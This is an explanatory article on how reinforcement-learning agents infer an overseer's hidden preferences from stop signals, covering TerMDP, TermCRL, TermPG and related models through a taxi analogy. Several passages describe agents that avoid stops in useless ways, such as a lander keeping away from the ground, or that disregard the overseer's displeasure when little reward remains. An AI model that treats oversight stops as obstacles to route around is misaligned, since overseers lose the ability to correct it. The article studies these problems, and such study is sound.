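# Learning from stop signals: how agents infer an overseer's hidden preferences while maximising reward

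## The problem of learning from stops

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer normally writes the rule that assigns the reward. In many deployments, a person or program called the overseer also watches the agent and can switch it off. The overseer might be a safety driver in a test car or an operator in a data centre. A stop occurs when the overseer ends the run without giving a reason. The reward may not include the overseer's dislikes, so to take them into account, the agent has to infer them from when the overseer did and didn't stop it.

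A taxi driver, for example, takes the same passenger around the city every morning for up to an hour and earns money for each hundred metres covered. Most rides last the full hour, but on some mornings the passenger asks to get out early, pays what the meter shows and leaves without explaining why. The driver wants to know what went wrong, because an early exit loses the rest of the fare. It could have been the speed, the hard braking ten minutes earlier or the lorry they were following. The driver gets no more information until the next day's ride, which will also either end early or last the full hour.

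### Basic terms

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, most of which apply directly to the taxi. A state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic. An action is what the agent does, such as braking or turning left. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness; "brake late at red lights" is part of a policy. After each action the agent enters a new state and receives a task reward, which here is the fare for the distance covered in that step. An episode is one ride, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process.

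The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. It usually includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a euro the driver earns 100 steps from now counts for about 37 cents. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A driver deciding whether to brake or accelerate at an amber light is comparing two Q-values, the expected earnings from the rest of the ride after each action.

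A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a limit d on the total cost. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. For example, a driver might be told to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than two hard brakings per ride. The taxi driver with the silent passenger knows neither c nor d. The hidden cost c(s, a) measures how much the passenger dislikes action a in state s, and the driver sees only the consequences of that dislike.

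### Stops beside other kinds of feedback

Suppose the passenger hates hard braking. The clearest way to tell the driver would be to score every step, with minus three at the crossing where the driver braked late and zero everywhere else. The driver would then know which action was at fault and how serious it was. But the passenger would have to grade the driving every few seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this usually impractical because it takes effort, learning has to wait for each grade, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers.

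In a demonstration, the passenger takes the wheel and drives the way they like. One demonstration carries a lot of information, since at every junction it is evidence against all the actions the passenger could have taken but didn't. However, the passenger has to be able to drive, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Comparing two runs is much easier for the passenger, who watches recordings of two rides and picks the better one. The driver learns which ride is better but not why, so it may well attribute the choice to the wrong feature.

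The difference in effort has been measured. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who taught a robot by answering preference queries with 12 people from an earlier experiment who guided a robot by hand. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the hand-guiding. Simulations tend to assume a similar gap. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assigns a burden of 20 to each preference query and between 50 and 200 to teaching a skill, depending on the teacher's experience.

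An intervention is a stop after which the overseer may take control for a while before handing it back. In a car with dual controls, the passenger could brake early at one crossing and then let the driver carry on. The driver learns that something was wrong and sees what the passenger would have done instead at that crossing. Intervening takes skill and effort. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot that picked up and placed objects, and more precise corrections were associated with more physical effort. The participants also tended to withhold corrections that an incompetent robot needed and to give unnecessary ones to a highly competent robot. Whether people corrected the robot therefore depended partly on its general competence, so a learner that treats every correction as a judgement of the latest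 movement will misread some of them.

A passenger overseeing a driver can stop the ride with one word or one press of a button. The passenger needs no driving skill and no opinion about what the driver should have done. Most of the effort goes into watching, since the passenger has to follow the ride to end it in time. From the stop, the driver learns that the passenger preferred ending the ride to continuing it.

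Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn that preference into a formula. They treat a stop as a choice between two trajectories. One is the run the agent was going to complete. The other is identical up to the stop, after which the agent stands still for the remaining time. If R(go) and R(halt) are the values the overseer places on them, then

P(stop) = exp(β·R(halt)) / [exp(β·R(halt)) + exp(β·R(go))]

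where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The stretch before the stop is common to both trajectories and cancels out. With β = 1, a passenger who values standing still at 0 and the rest of the ride at −2 will stop it with probability 0.88. Jeon and colleagues also see evidence in the choice of stopping over other kinds of feedback. A passenger who could have said "slower, please" and got out instead has revealed something by doing so.

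Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections fit the same formula with different sets of options, so they can be ranked. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a range of reward functions remains consistent with each type of feedback from an ideal teacher in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed the range most and stops least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most and stops still narrowed it least. This is because a stop compares a run with a cut-off version of itself, so it gives information only about what happens in that run, whereas a comparison can involve any two runs.

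One exception to the ranking is a grid with lava, where Larian and colleagues found that stops beat randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered where the agent was about to enter the lava, which was the most important thing to learn about, while two random runs seldom differed in how much lava they touched. The lava grid is arguably closer to how people use stop buttons in practice, where an overseer watches for one serious danger.

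### Why designers rely on stops

The passenger's preferences are hard to write down as a penalty. A penalty for every braking above some threshold would also punish the driver for braking to avoid a cyclist, and an exemption for emergencies would require someone to define an emergency. The penalty would also have to account for the distance to the lorry ahead, the choice of route, and how to weigh one annoyance against another. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) list passengers in autonomous vehicles, users of recommender systems and operators of data-centre cooling as people whose preferences matter, and argue that a reward function that captures these preferences may be highly complex. They propose that the agent learn the preferences from the stops themselves, and model the problem as a Termination Markov decision process (TerMDP),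 in which hidden costs add up over an episode and raise the chance of a stop.

People also stop machines whether or not anyone plans to learn from the stops. Someone who hits the button in a panic wants to prevent a crash, and reveals information about their preferences only as a by-product. Jeon and colleagues describe this as people "leaking" information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) calls the emergency stop the simplest form of human supervision to deploy. According to *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), stops are everywhere in robotics but have received little attention as a learning signal.

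*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that yes-or-no ratings are quick and easy to give, but that a learner needs more of them. A stop is also a yes-or-no signal, and the learner cannot ask for one when it would be useful. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that stops should only supplement other feedback, because they are infrequent and each one conveys so little information.

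Stop signals do seem to help as a supplement to other feedback. Baur and colleagues simulated several types of feedback in a grid world with sparse rewards, and scored the learned policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal. A learner with a single demonstration scored 95, and adding 256 stop signals brought it to 100. The same addition raised a learner with 64 ratings from 58.8 to 70.6. Some of that gain may reflect the extra data. The taxi driver has the fare as a second source of information, as Kaufmann and colleagues recommend.

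### Three difficulties

**A stop does not identify the step that caused it.** Suppose a passenger ends a 100-step ride at step 60 because hard braking at step 22 left them feeling steadily worse. The driver's record contains 60 states and 60 actions, and shows that the passenger did nothing for 59 steps and then ended the ride. Nothing in the record marks step 22 as the cause. If exactly one action was to blame, there are 60 candidates. If any combination of actions could be to blame, there are 2⁶⁰ − 1 possibilities, more than a quintillion. Working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome is called credit assignment, a problem that *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) traces back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

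The obvious remedy is to apply a penalty of one at step 60 and discount it over the earlier steps. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* points out that discounting gives a stronger signal to actions close to the outcome, whatever their relevance. With γ = 0.9, the action at step 59 receives 0.9 of the penalty, while the braking at step 22 receives 0.9³⁸, or about 0.02. The driver therefore becomes careful about whatever was happening around step 60, even if the road was empty by then. Raising γ to 0.99 increases step 22's share to 0.68, but the shares of the harmless steps on either side of it rise by almost the same amount.

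More rides help narrow down the cause. If rides with hard braking often end early and gentle ones mostly run the full hour, the braking becomes a more likely cause. Steps without a stop are also evidence about the hidden costs, as Tennenholtz and colleagues point out. But the driver still has to assume whether the cause lies before or after the stop, because a passenger who gets out because the motorway is coming up and one who has had enough of the jolting can leave exactly the same record. In the models of Tennenholtz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues, the chance of a stop depends on what the agent has already done, so the possible causes lie in steps 1 to 60. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, the past cancels out and the passenger is objecting to what comes next, so the possible causes lie in steps 61 to 100, which never took place.

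**Avoiding stops may reduce reward.** Suppose gentle driving earns 1 per step and fast driving earns 1.5. A gentle ride lasts all 100 steps and earns 100. If the passenger ends fast rides at step 60, they earn 90, so the driver does best by driving gently, as the passenger prefers. But if the passenger tolerates fast driving until step 80, a fast ride earns 120, and a driver who cares only about the fare will keep driving fast despite the early exits. The designer can add a penalty for each stop, but a penalty that is too small won't change the driver's behaviour, and one that is too large will make the driver go excessively slowly to avoid being stopped. The right size depends on how much fare the passenger's comfort is worth, which the designer can't determine from a record of stops.

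**Many behaviours avoid stops, and some of them are useless.** A taxi that never leaves the kerb, for example, will not brake hard. A driver paid by the fare would not make this mistake, because a parked car earns nothing, but a driver paid by the hour might. Pronovost and colleagues observe that an intervention marks a behaviour that should not continue without specifying what should replace it. In their experiments, a simulated lander learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground. Collecting more stops may not solve the problem, since stops came last in the ranking by Larian and colleagues even when the supply was unlimited. In simulations by Baur and colleagues, stops identified the unsafe regions well but gave the learner little guidance beyond avoiding them.

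## A formal model of an overseer who stops the agent

In the Termination Markov decision process (TerMDP) of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the overseer keeps a running total of the hidden costs. This total determines the chance of a stop at each step, but the agent never sees it.

### Hidden costs and the chance of a stop

An episode lasts at most H steps. At step h the agent is in state s_h, takes action a_h and receives a task reward between 0 and 1. The overseer adds the hidden cost of that action to its total C_h:

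C_h = c₁(s₁, a₁) + c₂(s₂, a₂) + … + c_h(s_h, a_h)

It then ends the episode with probability

P(stop at step h) = ρ(C_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here ρ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The number b, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call the bias, works like the overseer's patience, because the probability of a stop reaches 0.5 when the total reaches b. After a stop, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Otherwise, it moves to the next state as in any Markov decision process.

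Suppose the passenger has b = 4 and every offence, such as braking hard, costs 1. The table gives the chance of a stop at each step. The last column gives the average number of further steps before the passenger gets out, if the driver commits no more offences and the ride has no time limit.

| Offences so far | Chance of a stop at each step | Expected further steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 55 |
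| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.1 |

The chance of a stop applies at every step, so even a small one matters over a long ride. With no offences, the chance is 0.018 per step, and only 16% of 100-step rides run to the end. A more patient passenger with b = 6 would let 78% of them finish. Offences stay in the total, so hard braking at step 22 raises the chance of a stop at that step and every later one.

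Costs can be negative too. If a smooth stretch of road has a cost of −1, it cancels one earlier offence.

### Why the agent needs to know the total

Two drivers wait at the same crossing in identical cars. One has committed no offences and the other has committed four. Each can take a shortcut that adds 1 to the passenger's annoyance and earns as much as five ordinary steps. For the first driver, the shortcut cuts the expected remainder of the ride from 55 steps to 20, so it isn't worth taking. The second driver can expect only one more step anyway and loses about 0.6 of a step by taking the shortcut, so it is worth taking. The best action differs although the state is the same, so a policy based only on the crossing can't be right for both drivers.

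The process is therefore not Markov, since what happens next depends on more than the current state and action. A policy could take the whole history as its input, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are about ten trillion after ten steps.

The driver doesn't need most of that information. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a policy using only the current state and the accumulated cost can do as well as the best policy that remembers everything. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, and it doesn't depend on the past. One step earlier, the past can affect the future only through the chance of a stop, which depends on the total cost so far. The next total is the current total plus the cost of the next action, so it doesn't matter how the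 current total came about. Two histories that lead to the same state with the same total therefore allow the same expected future reward, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Once the total is part of the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. The agent still has to estimate the total, because it doesn't know the costs.

### Stops as discounting

If no action has any cost, the chance of a stop is ρ(−b) at every step, so the agent survives each step with probability 1 − ρ(−b). A reward ten steps ahead reaches the agent only if it survives ten more steps, so the reward's expected value is (1 − ρ(−b))¹⁰ times its face value. This is ordinary discounting with γ = 1 − ρ(−b), which is 0.982 for b = 4. Both the preprint and the conference version by Tennenholtz and colleagues print γ = ρ(−b) instead. That would make the discount factor 0.018, and a reward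 two steps away would have almost no value. The printed formula also contradicts their definition of ρ as the chance of a stop, and the appendix, which uses one minus this chance, so it is probably a misprint.

With costs, the discount factor changes during the ride. If C is the total after action a, the value of taking that action is

Q(s, C, a) = r(s, a) + [1 − ρ(C − b)] · E[Q(s′, C + c(s′, a′), a′)]

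where E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. After two offences the driver values the future at 0.88 per step, and after four at 0.5.

The formula contains no penalty for upsetting the passenger, so hidden costs matter to the agent only because they shorten the ride. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and maximising reward are aligned, since an agent that runs for longer collects more reward. This is true of stops, but it does not make the agent considerate. A driver has little reason to improve when the passenger is already close to leaving. The driver with four offences took the shortcut because there was almost no future reward left to lose.

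### Estimating the costs

To learn the costs, the agent looks for the values that make its record of stops and continuations most probable. For a single ride that ends with a stop at step t, the logarithm of this probability is

log(1 − ρ(C₁ − b)) + … + log(1 − ρ(C_{t−1} − b)) + log ρ(C_t − b)

A ride that runs to the end has only terms of the first kind. The agent adds up these expressions over all its rides, subtracts a small penalty λ‖c‖² for large costs, and picks the costs that give the highest result. This procedure is regularised logistic regression. The penalty keeps an action's estimated cost at zero until the agent has tried it.

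Most of the terms in the likelihood come from steps at which the overseer did not stop the agent. In the earlier ride, the driver brakes hard at step 22 and the passenger gets out at step 60. Suppose the driver knows that b = 4 and that nothing else can bother this passenger, and wants to know whether the penalty for hard braking is 0 or 2. If it is 2, the chance of a stop at each step from step 22 onwards is 0.119 instead of 0.018, so the stop at step 60 is 6.6 times as probable. But the passenger also stayed in the car at steps 22 to 59, and staying at each of these 38 steps is 0.897 times as probable if the penalty is 2. The overall ratio is 6.6 × 0.897³⁸, or about 0.11, so the ride is roughly nine times more probable if the penalty is 0.

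If the passenger had got out at step 25, only three quiet steps would have followed the braking, and the record would favour a cost of 2 by almost five to one. In this comparison, it takes about 17 quiet steps to outweigh a stop.

The model could mislead the driver because it assumes that the chance of a stop jumps as soon as the driver brakes and then stays constant. If a passenger feels slightly sick after the braking, gets steadily worse and leaves 38 steps later, the driver would wrongly conclude that the braking was probably harmless. How long people actually take to stop a machine has to be measured.

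Feedback at every step also lets the agent separate the cost of one action from the cost of the next. Suppose the driver could see the chance of a stop directly, and it was 0.018, 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.047 over five steps. With b = 4, the total costs after each step are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 1. The differences between these totals show that the third action cost 2 and the fifth reduced the total by 1. If the driver doesn't know b, the first step reveals only the first cost minus b, and Tennenholtz and colleagues treat the two as a single number in their proofs. The driver actually sees only whether a stop happens at each step and has to estimate the chances from many rides, but can still recover the differences.

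This would not work with only one verdict at the end of each ride. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in one state, passes through a second and then reaches the end. The agent can't tell from a single verdict on the whole run which of the two states was at fault. To find out, it would also have to try a run that skips the second state, which not every environment allows.

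### How quickly the estimates improve

Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues limits the error of each estimated cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all episodes, all states and actions, and all steps before the last,

|estimated cost − true cost| ≤ O( √(κSAHL³ / n) · log(…) )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of episodes and with 1/δ. Because n is under the square root, the agent needs four times as many visits to halve the error.

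The theorem assumes that the overseer follows the logistic formula exactly and keeps the same hidden costs in every episode. It also assumes that the agent knows an upper bound L on the overall size of the costs, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. The count n is separate for each step of the episode, because an action's cost may differ from step to step. Braking at the crossing at step 22 is therefore counted separately from braking there at step 23. A driver who has done each 50 times has two estimates based on 50 visits each, and can't combine them into one based on 100.

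The remaining symbol, κ, measures how flat the logistic curve gets. If the chance of a stop is p, the slope of the curve is p(1 − p), and κ is the largest value the reciprocal of this slope can take. At the midpoint, where p = 0.5, the reciprocal is 4. At p = 0.12 it is 9.5, at p = 0.018 it is about 57, and at p = 0.001 it is about 1,000. The slope is symmetric about the midpoint, so the reciprocal is also about 57 at p = 0.982.

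Where the curve is flat, another offence hardly changes the chance of a stop. The first offence raises it only from 0.018 to 0.047, while the fourth raises it from 0.27 to 0.50. In the simplest case, with one unknown cost and n observations at the same chance of a stop, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × slope), where the slope is that of the curve at that point. For a standard error of 0.1, the driver needs about 400 observations at the midpoint, where the stop probability is 0.5, and about 5,700 where it is 0.018.

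The agent therefore learns slowly from an overseer who almost never stops it or almost always does. Tennenholtz and colleagues also point out that when stops are rare, episodes are long and each stop has many possible causes, and that when stops are almost certain, most episodes end after the first step, so the agent learns little about later steps.

The guarantee is weaker still because κ is defined over every history that the agent could in principle produce. A driver who could brake hard at all 100 steps could reach a total of 100, for which the reciprocal slope is about 5 × 10⁴¹. This ride counts towards κ even though the passenger would get out long before the total reached 100.

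Even with a moderate κ, the theorem guarantees little for realistic amounts of data. Suppose a ride can include at most eight offences, so that κ is 57, and there are 10 states, 2 actions, 100 steps and L = 10. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, the driver would need 114 million visits to guarantee an error below 1, the cost of a single offence. The version that Tennenholtz and colleagues prove in their appendix has H^2.5 in place of H, which raises this to 114 billion. Worst-case guarantees are often far more pessimistic than typical results. The theorem is useful for showing that stops can in principle reveal the cost of each individual action, and that the error for an action shrinks as the agent repeats it.

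### TermCRL: learning while driving

The agent must also choose how to act while it is still learning the costs. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose Termination Confidence Reinforcement Learning (TermCRL) for this. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the average rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the hidden costs. It then makes these estimates more favourable by adding a bonus to each reward, which covers the uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and subtracting a margin from each cost. Theorem 1 gives the size of this margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The algorithm computes the best policy under the adjusted estimates, follows it for one episode, and then updates the estimates.

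Suppose the estimated cost of hard braking is 1.2, with a margin of 0.9. The driver plans as if the cost were 0.3. After four times as many visits, the margin is 0.45, and if the estimate hasn't changed, the driver plans with 0.75. If hard braking looks worthwhile on the favourable assumption, the driver will try it. Either it is worthwhile, or the driver gains data that reduce the margin. A driver who assumed the worst might give up hard braking after one unlucky stop and never find out that the passenger had left for another reason.

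TermCRL is designed to try actions that may annoy passengers until it has enough evidence to rule those actions out. Its guarantee counts the fare the driver loses in the process, but not the passengers' discomfort. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but much less so for a machine that can injure someone.

Planning requires one more approximation, because the accumulated cost can be any real number and the planner can't compute a value for every possible total. Tennenholtz and colleagues round each cost down to a multiple of a small number Δ, which leaves a finite number of totals. They show that rounding changes the value of a policy by at most H³Δ/2. With 100 steps and Δ equal to one millionth, the loss is at most half the largest reward available in a single step. Rounding down also keeps the estimates favourable. If all costs are positive, the planner can stop counting once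 the total is far above b, because a stop is then almost certain and further offences make little difference.

The guarantee for TermCRL concerns its regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned over K episodes and what the algorithm earns. Theorem 2 states that, with high probability,

Regret(K) ≤ O( √(κS²A²H^8.5 L³K · log³(SAHK/δ)) )

The regret grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per ride goes to zero as the number of rides increases. In the example above, a driver can't lose more than 100 per ride, because there are 100 steps with a reward of at most 1. But the other factors in the bound are so large that, with the same numbers and again without constants and logarithms, it falls below this limit only after about 2 × 10²⁰ rides. The bound therefore shows that the algorithm eventually learns to act well, but gives no useful estimate of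 when. For their experiments, Tennenholtz and colleagues developed TermPG, a neural-network method that uses the same ideas without the guarantee.

### Does the agent have to learn every cost?

TermCRL is designed to estimate all the costs. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open whether this is necessary, but for some costs it clearly isn't. Suppose running a red light has a cost of either 3 or 30. The expected remainder of the ride falls from 55 steps to fewer than 3 at a cost of 3, and to almost nothing at a cost of 30, so the driver shouldn't run the light in either case. Telling the two values apart would require many rides that no sensible driver would take. Earlier work has established that κ is unavoidable when estimating the costs, but it might be avoidable if the aim is only to find a good policy.

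Results for a simpler problem, the logistic bandit, point in this direction. The agent repeatedly picks an action, such as which advertisement to show, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is a logistic function of the action's features. There are no states, and a bad choice has no later consequences. According to Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, a typical click probability of 0.001 gives a κ of about 1,000, and the regret bounds of all earlier algorithms were proportional to κ. Their algorithm's bound is roughly d√T + κ, where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds, so κ no longer multiplies the fastest-growing term. They reason that where the logistic curve is flat, the agent's estimates are poor but its mistakes lose little reward, because all the actions there have nearly the same chance of success.

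Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, found that a flat curve can even help. In the long run, their algorithm's regret grows as d√(T/κ*), where κ* is the reciprocal slope at the best action, so a flatter curve around that action means less regret. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this long-run rate. The difficulty remains in an early phase, when the agent still tries very bad actions from which it learns little.

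Regret bounds improved in a similar way for Markov decision processes in which the next state follows a logistic model with several outcomes. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) explains that κ grows with the number of reachable states, which threatened to cancel the benefit of such models. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation* (2024) removed κ from the dominant term of the regret. According to *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024), κ multiplied √K in the first algorithm's bound, but in later bounds it appears only in a term that doesn't grow with K.

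None of these results applies directly to the TerMDP, where the chance of a stop depends on a hidden total and the agent loses all later rewards after a stop. The argument about mistakes that do little harm is also weaker there. Near the bottom of the curve, one offence raises the chance of a stop by only 0.03. That would hardly matter in a bandit, but the taxi driver faces the increase at every remaining step, so one offence at the start of a 100-step ride cuts the chance of reaching the end from 16% to below 1%. At the top of the curve the argument holds, because the ride is nearly over anyway. An algorithm for the TerMDP could probably ignore differences between very bad actions, but it would still have to learn small costs accurately when stops are rare.

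### Overseers who don't simply add up costs

Tennenholtz and colleagues name the linear sum as the main limitation of their model. Because the overseer only adds up costs, the order and spacing of offences make no difference. Four hard brakings within a minute count the same as four spread over an hour. The total also never fades, so a passenger who was jolted at the start is just as likely to leave an hour later, unless something with a negative cost has offset the jolt. Enlarging the state can capture some interactions between actions. If a second lane change is annoying only because it comes right after the first, the state can record the last few manoeuvres, but the driver then has more costs to learn.

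Tennenholtz and colleagues defend their model by citing good results with human stopping data in a driving game. They also note that research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act, makes the same assumption about rewards.

Other models don't use a running total. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) also uses the name TerMDP, but describes a person who can take over from a fixed agent for a set number of steps and incurs a penalty each time. The best moment to intervene then depends on how well the person and the agent would each do from the current state, so the person looks ahead, as in the formula of Jeon and colleagues. In this model the person does the learning, because they usually don't know the agent's policy and have to judge when it will fail.

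A year after the original model, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, generalised it to overseers who forget and who can do more than stop the agent. In a dynamic contextual Markov decision process (DCMDP), each step has a context, such as the mood of a user, which affects both the rewards and the next state. In the logistic version, the probability of each context depends on a weighted sum over the past:

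σ_h = f(step h−1) + α·f(step h−2) + α²·f(step h−3) + …

The unknown function f represents the hidden cost and has one value for each context except the last, which serves as a reference. A softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two outcomes, turns the sums into probabilities. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly earlier steps lose weight in the sums. With α = 0.9, a step has lost about 65% of its weight after ten further steps, and with α = 1 it keeps its full weight. The TerMDP is the special case with α = 1 and two contexts, "running" and "stopped". With more contexts, the model can also describe a passenger who takes the wheel for a while and then hands it back, or one who gradually loses trust in the driver.

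The fading sum is motivated by the Rescorla–Wagner model from psychology, which describes how repeated exposure to a stimulus has less and less effect on an animal or a person. Tennenholtz and colleagues apply a simple version to a recommender system that asks users to rate items. Questions about items a user likes raise their engagement, questions about items they dislike lower it, and α determines how much of the earlier engagement carries over. Less engaged users are less likely to answer.

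Much of the theory still applies. The current state and the weighted sum are all the agent needs to know about the past, and the error in f again shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Planning is harder because each context has its own sum, and the agent knows only a range for each. With M + 1 contexts, there are 2^M ways of setting the sums to the top or bottom of their ranges. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the most favourable combination always sets the sums for the more valuable contexts to the top of their ranges and the others to the bottom. Only M combinations have this form, so for M = 6 the planner checks 6 instead of 64. The regret of the resulting algorithm still grows with √(κK), so the generalisation doesn't remove the difficulty with flat curves.

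They also built a practical version, DCZero, which extends MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search ahead. They tested it on simulated users based on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, with 300 recommendations per episode. Some simulated users came to prefer films like those they had just seen, and others grew tired of them. With α = 0.99, DCZero earned more reward than plain MuZero in both cases. It also did better than a MuZero variant that received the last 30 observations as input and could in principle have inferred the relevant history from them. The variant did better only at α = 0.1, when users forgot almost everything after one or two steps. An explicit running sum therefore seems to help most when the relevant past is long. But the simulated users followed the same weighted sum that DCZero assumes, so the experiment doesn't show whether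 real people's moods add up in this way.

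## A driving game in which the passenger ends the ride

TermCRL keeps a separate count for every state and action, which isn't practical when the state is an image of the road. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore built Termination Policy Gradient (TermPG), which uses neural networks instead of counts, and tested it in Backseat Driver, a driving game they created. The agent drives along an endless road with five lanes. At each decision it changes lane to the left or right, or stays where it is. It receives a reward of 0.1 for every car visible behind it on the screen, so overtaking increases its reward. Hitting another car ends the episode.

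The road also has coins on it, which the simulated passenger dislikes. Each coin has a hidden penalty of 1, the passenger's patience b is 6, and the passenger forgets anything more than 30 decisions old. The agent can see the coins but loses no reward for collecting them, so it can learn about the dislike only from stops. With no recent coins, the chance of a stop is 0.0025 per decision, and the passenger has a 93% chance of staying for the next 30 decisions. Three coins in quick succession reduce the chance of staying to 23%, and a fourth reduces it to 2%.

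### Learning the costs from windows

TermPG alternates between driving and learning. The agent first drives several rides with its current policy. The algorithm then cuts each ride into overlapping windows, one for each decision. Each window contains that decision and up to 29 earlier ones. The algorithm labels a window "stop" if the passenger gets out at its last decision, and "no stop" otherwise. If the passenger gets out at decision 60, the ride yields 59 "no stop" windows and one "stop" window.

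A cost network estimates the cost of taking a given action in a given state. To predict whether a window ends in a stop, the algorithm sums these estimates over the window, subtracts b, and applies the logistic function. Training adjusts both the network and b so that the predicted probabilities best fit the labels. This is logistic regression, as in TermCRL, with a network in place of a list of costs.

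The labels don't identify the decision at fault, but the network can still find it because it has to assign the same cost to the same situation in every window. If windows with coins end in a stop more often than windows without them, the predictions improve when coins get a positive cost. The cost of a lane change that is equally common in both kinds of window stays near zero. Unlike TermCRL, TermPG also assumes that costs don't depend on the step, so every coin the agent has collected contributes to the same estimate.

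TermPG trains three cost networks on different random samples of the stored rides. Their estimates tend to be similar for familiar situations but may differ widely for rare ones. For each decision, the algorithm uses the lowest of the three estimates. Like the margin that TermCRL subtracts, this encourages the agent to try actions it has little data on.

The algorithm takes the minimum at each decision separately, so the total can be lower than any single network's total. Suppose three networks estimate the costs of two decisions at 1.0 and 0.2, at 0.4 and 0.9, and at 0.7 and 0.6. Their totals are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, but the sum of the minima is 0.6. These gaps add up over 30 decisions, so TermPG's estimate may be far more optimistic for a whole window than for a single step.

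The policy receives this total along with the image. A standard method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

In the original TerMDP, all the agent needs to know about the past is the state and the total cost. With the window, it also needs to know when the costs were incurred. If one driver collected four coins 29 decisions ago and another collected four coins 10 decisions ago, both have a total of 4, but the first is about to be out of danger and the second faces about 20 more dangerous decisions. The policy can't distinguish these situations because the image covers only the last four time steps. The later model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, in which old costs fade gradually, avoids this problem because the next sum depends only on the current sum and the latest step.

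### Survival probability as a discount factor

The estimated total also determines how much weight the agent gives to the future. TermPG uses the Bellman equation of the TerMDP, with the estimated total Ĉ in place of the true one:

Q(s, Ĉ, a) = r(s, a) + γ(Ĉ) · E[Q(s′, Ĉ′, a′)], where γ(Ĉ) = 1 − ρ(Ĉ − b)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what comes next. The discount factor is the survival probability, which is the chance that the passenger stays in the car.

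*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that a fixed discount factor instead assumes a known, constant chance of the episode ending. Setting γ to 0.99 assumes a 1% risk per decision, whatever the agent does. In the coin game, the actual risk is 0.25% with no coins and about 50% with six.

An agent with a fixed discount can still learn to avoid stops, because rides that end early earn less, but it has to learn this from chance events. If it collects three coins and the passenger happens to stay, the ride looks as good as one without coins, so the agent needs many rides to average out the luck. With the survival discount, three coins reduce the discount factor from 0.9975 to 0.95 in every such ride, even when the passenger stays. Tennenholtz and colleagues say this makes the value estimates more accurate.

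Since the survival probability already accounts for stops on average, an agent that uses it shouldn't also treat each actual stop as the end of all reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and each step has a 10% risk of a stop. The expected future reward is 9, but an agent that counts the risk twice would estimate it at about 4.3. Truncation avoids this double counting by ending data collection at a stop while still including the value of the steps that would have followed.

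### What the agent gives up to avoid a stop

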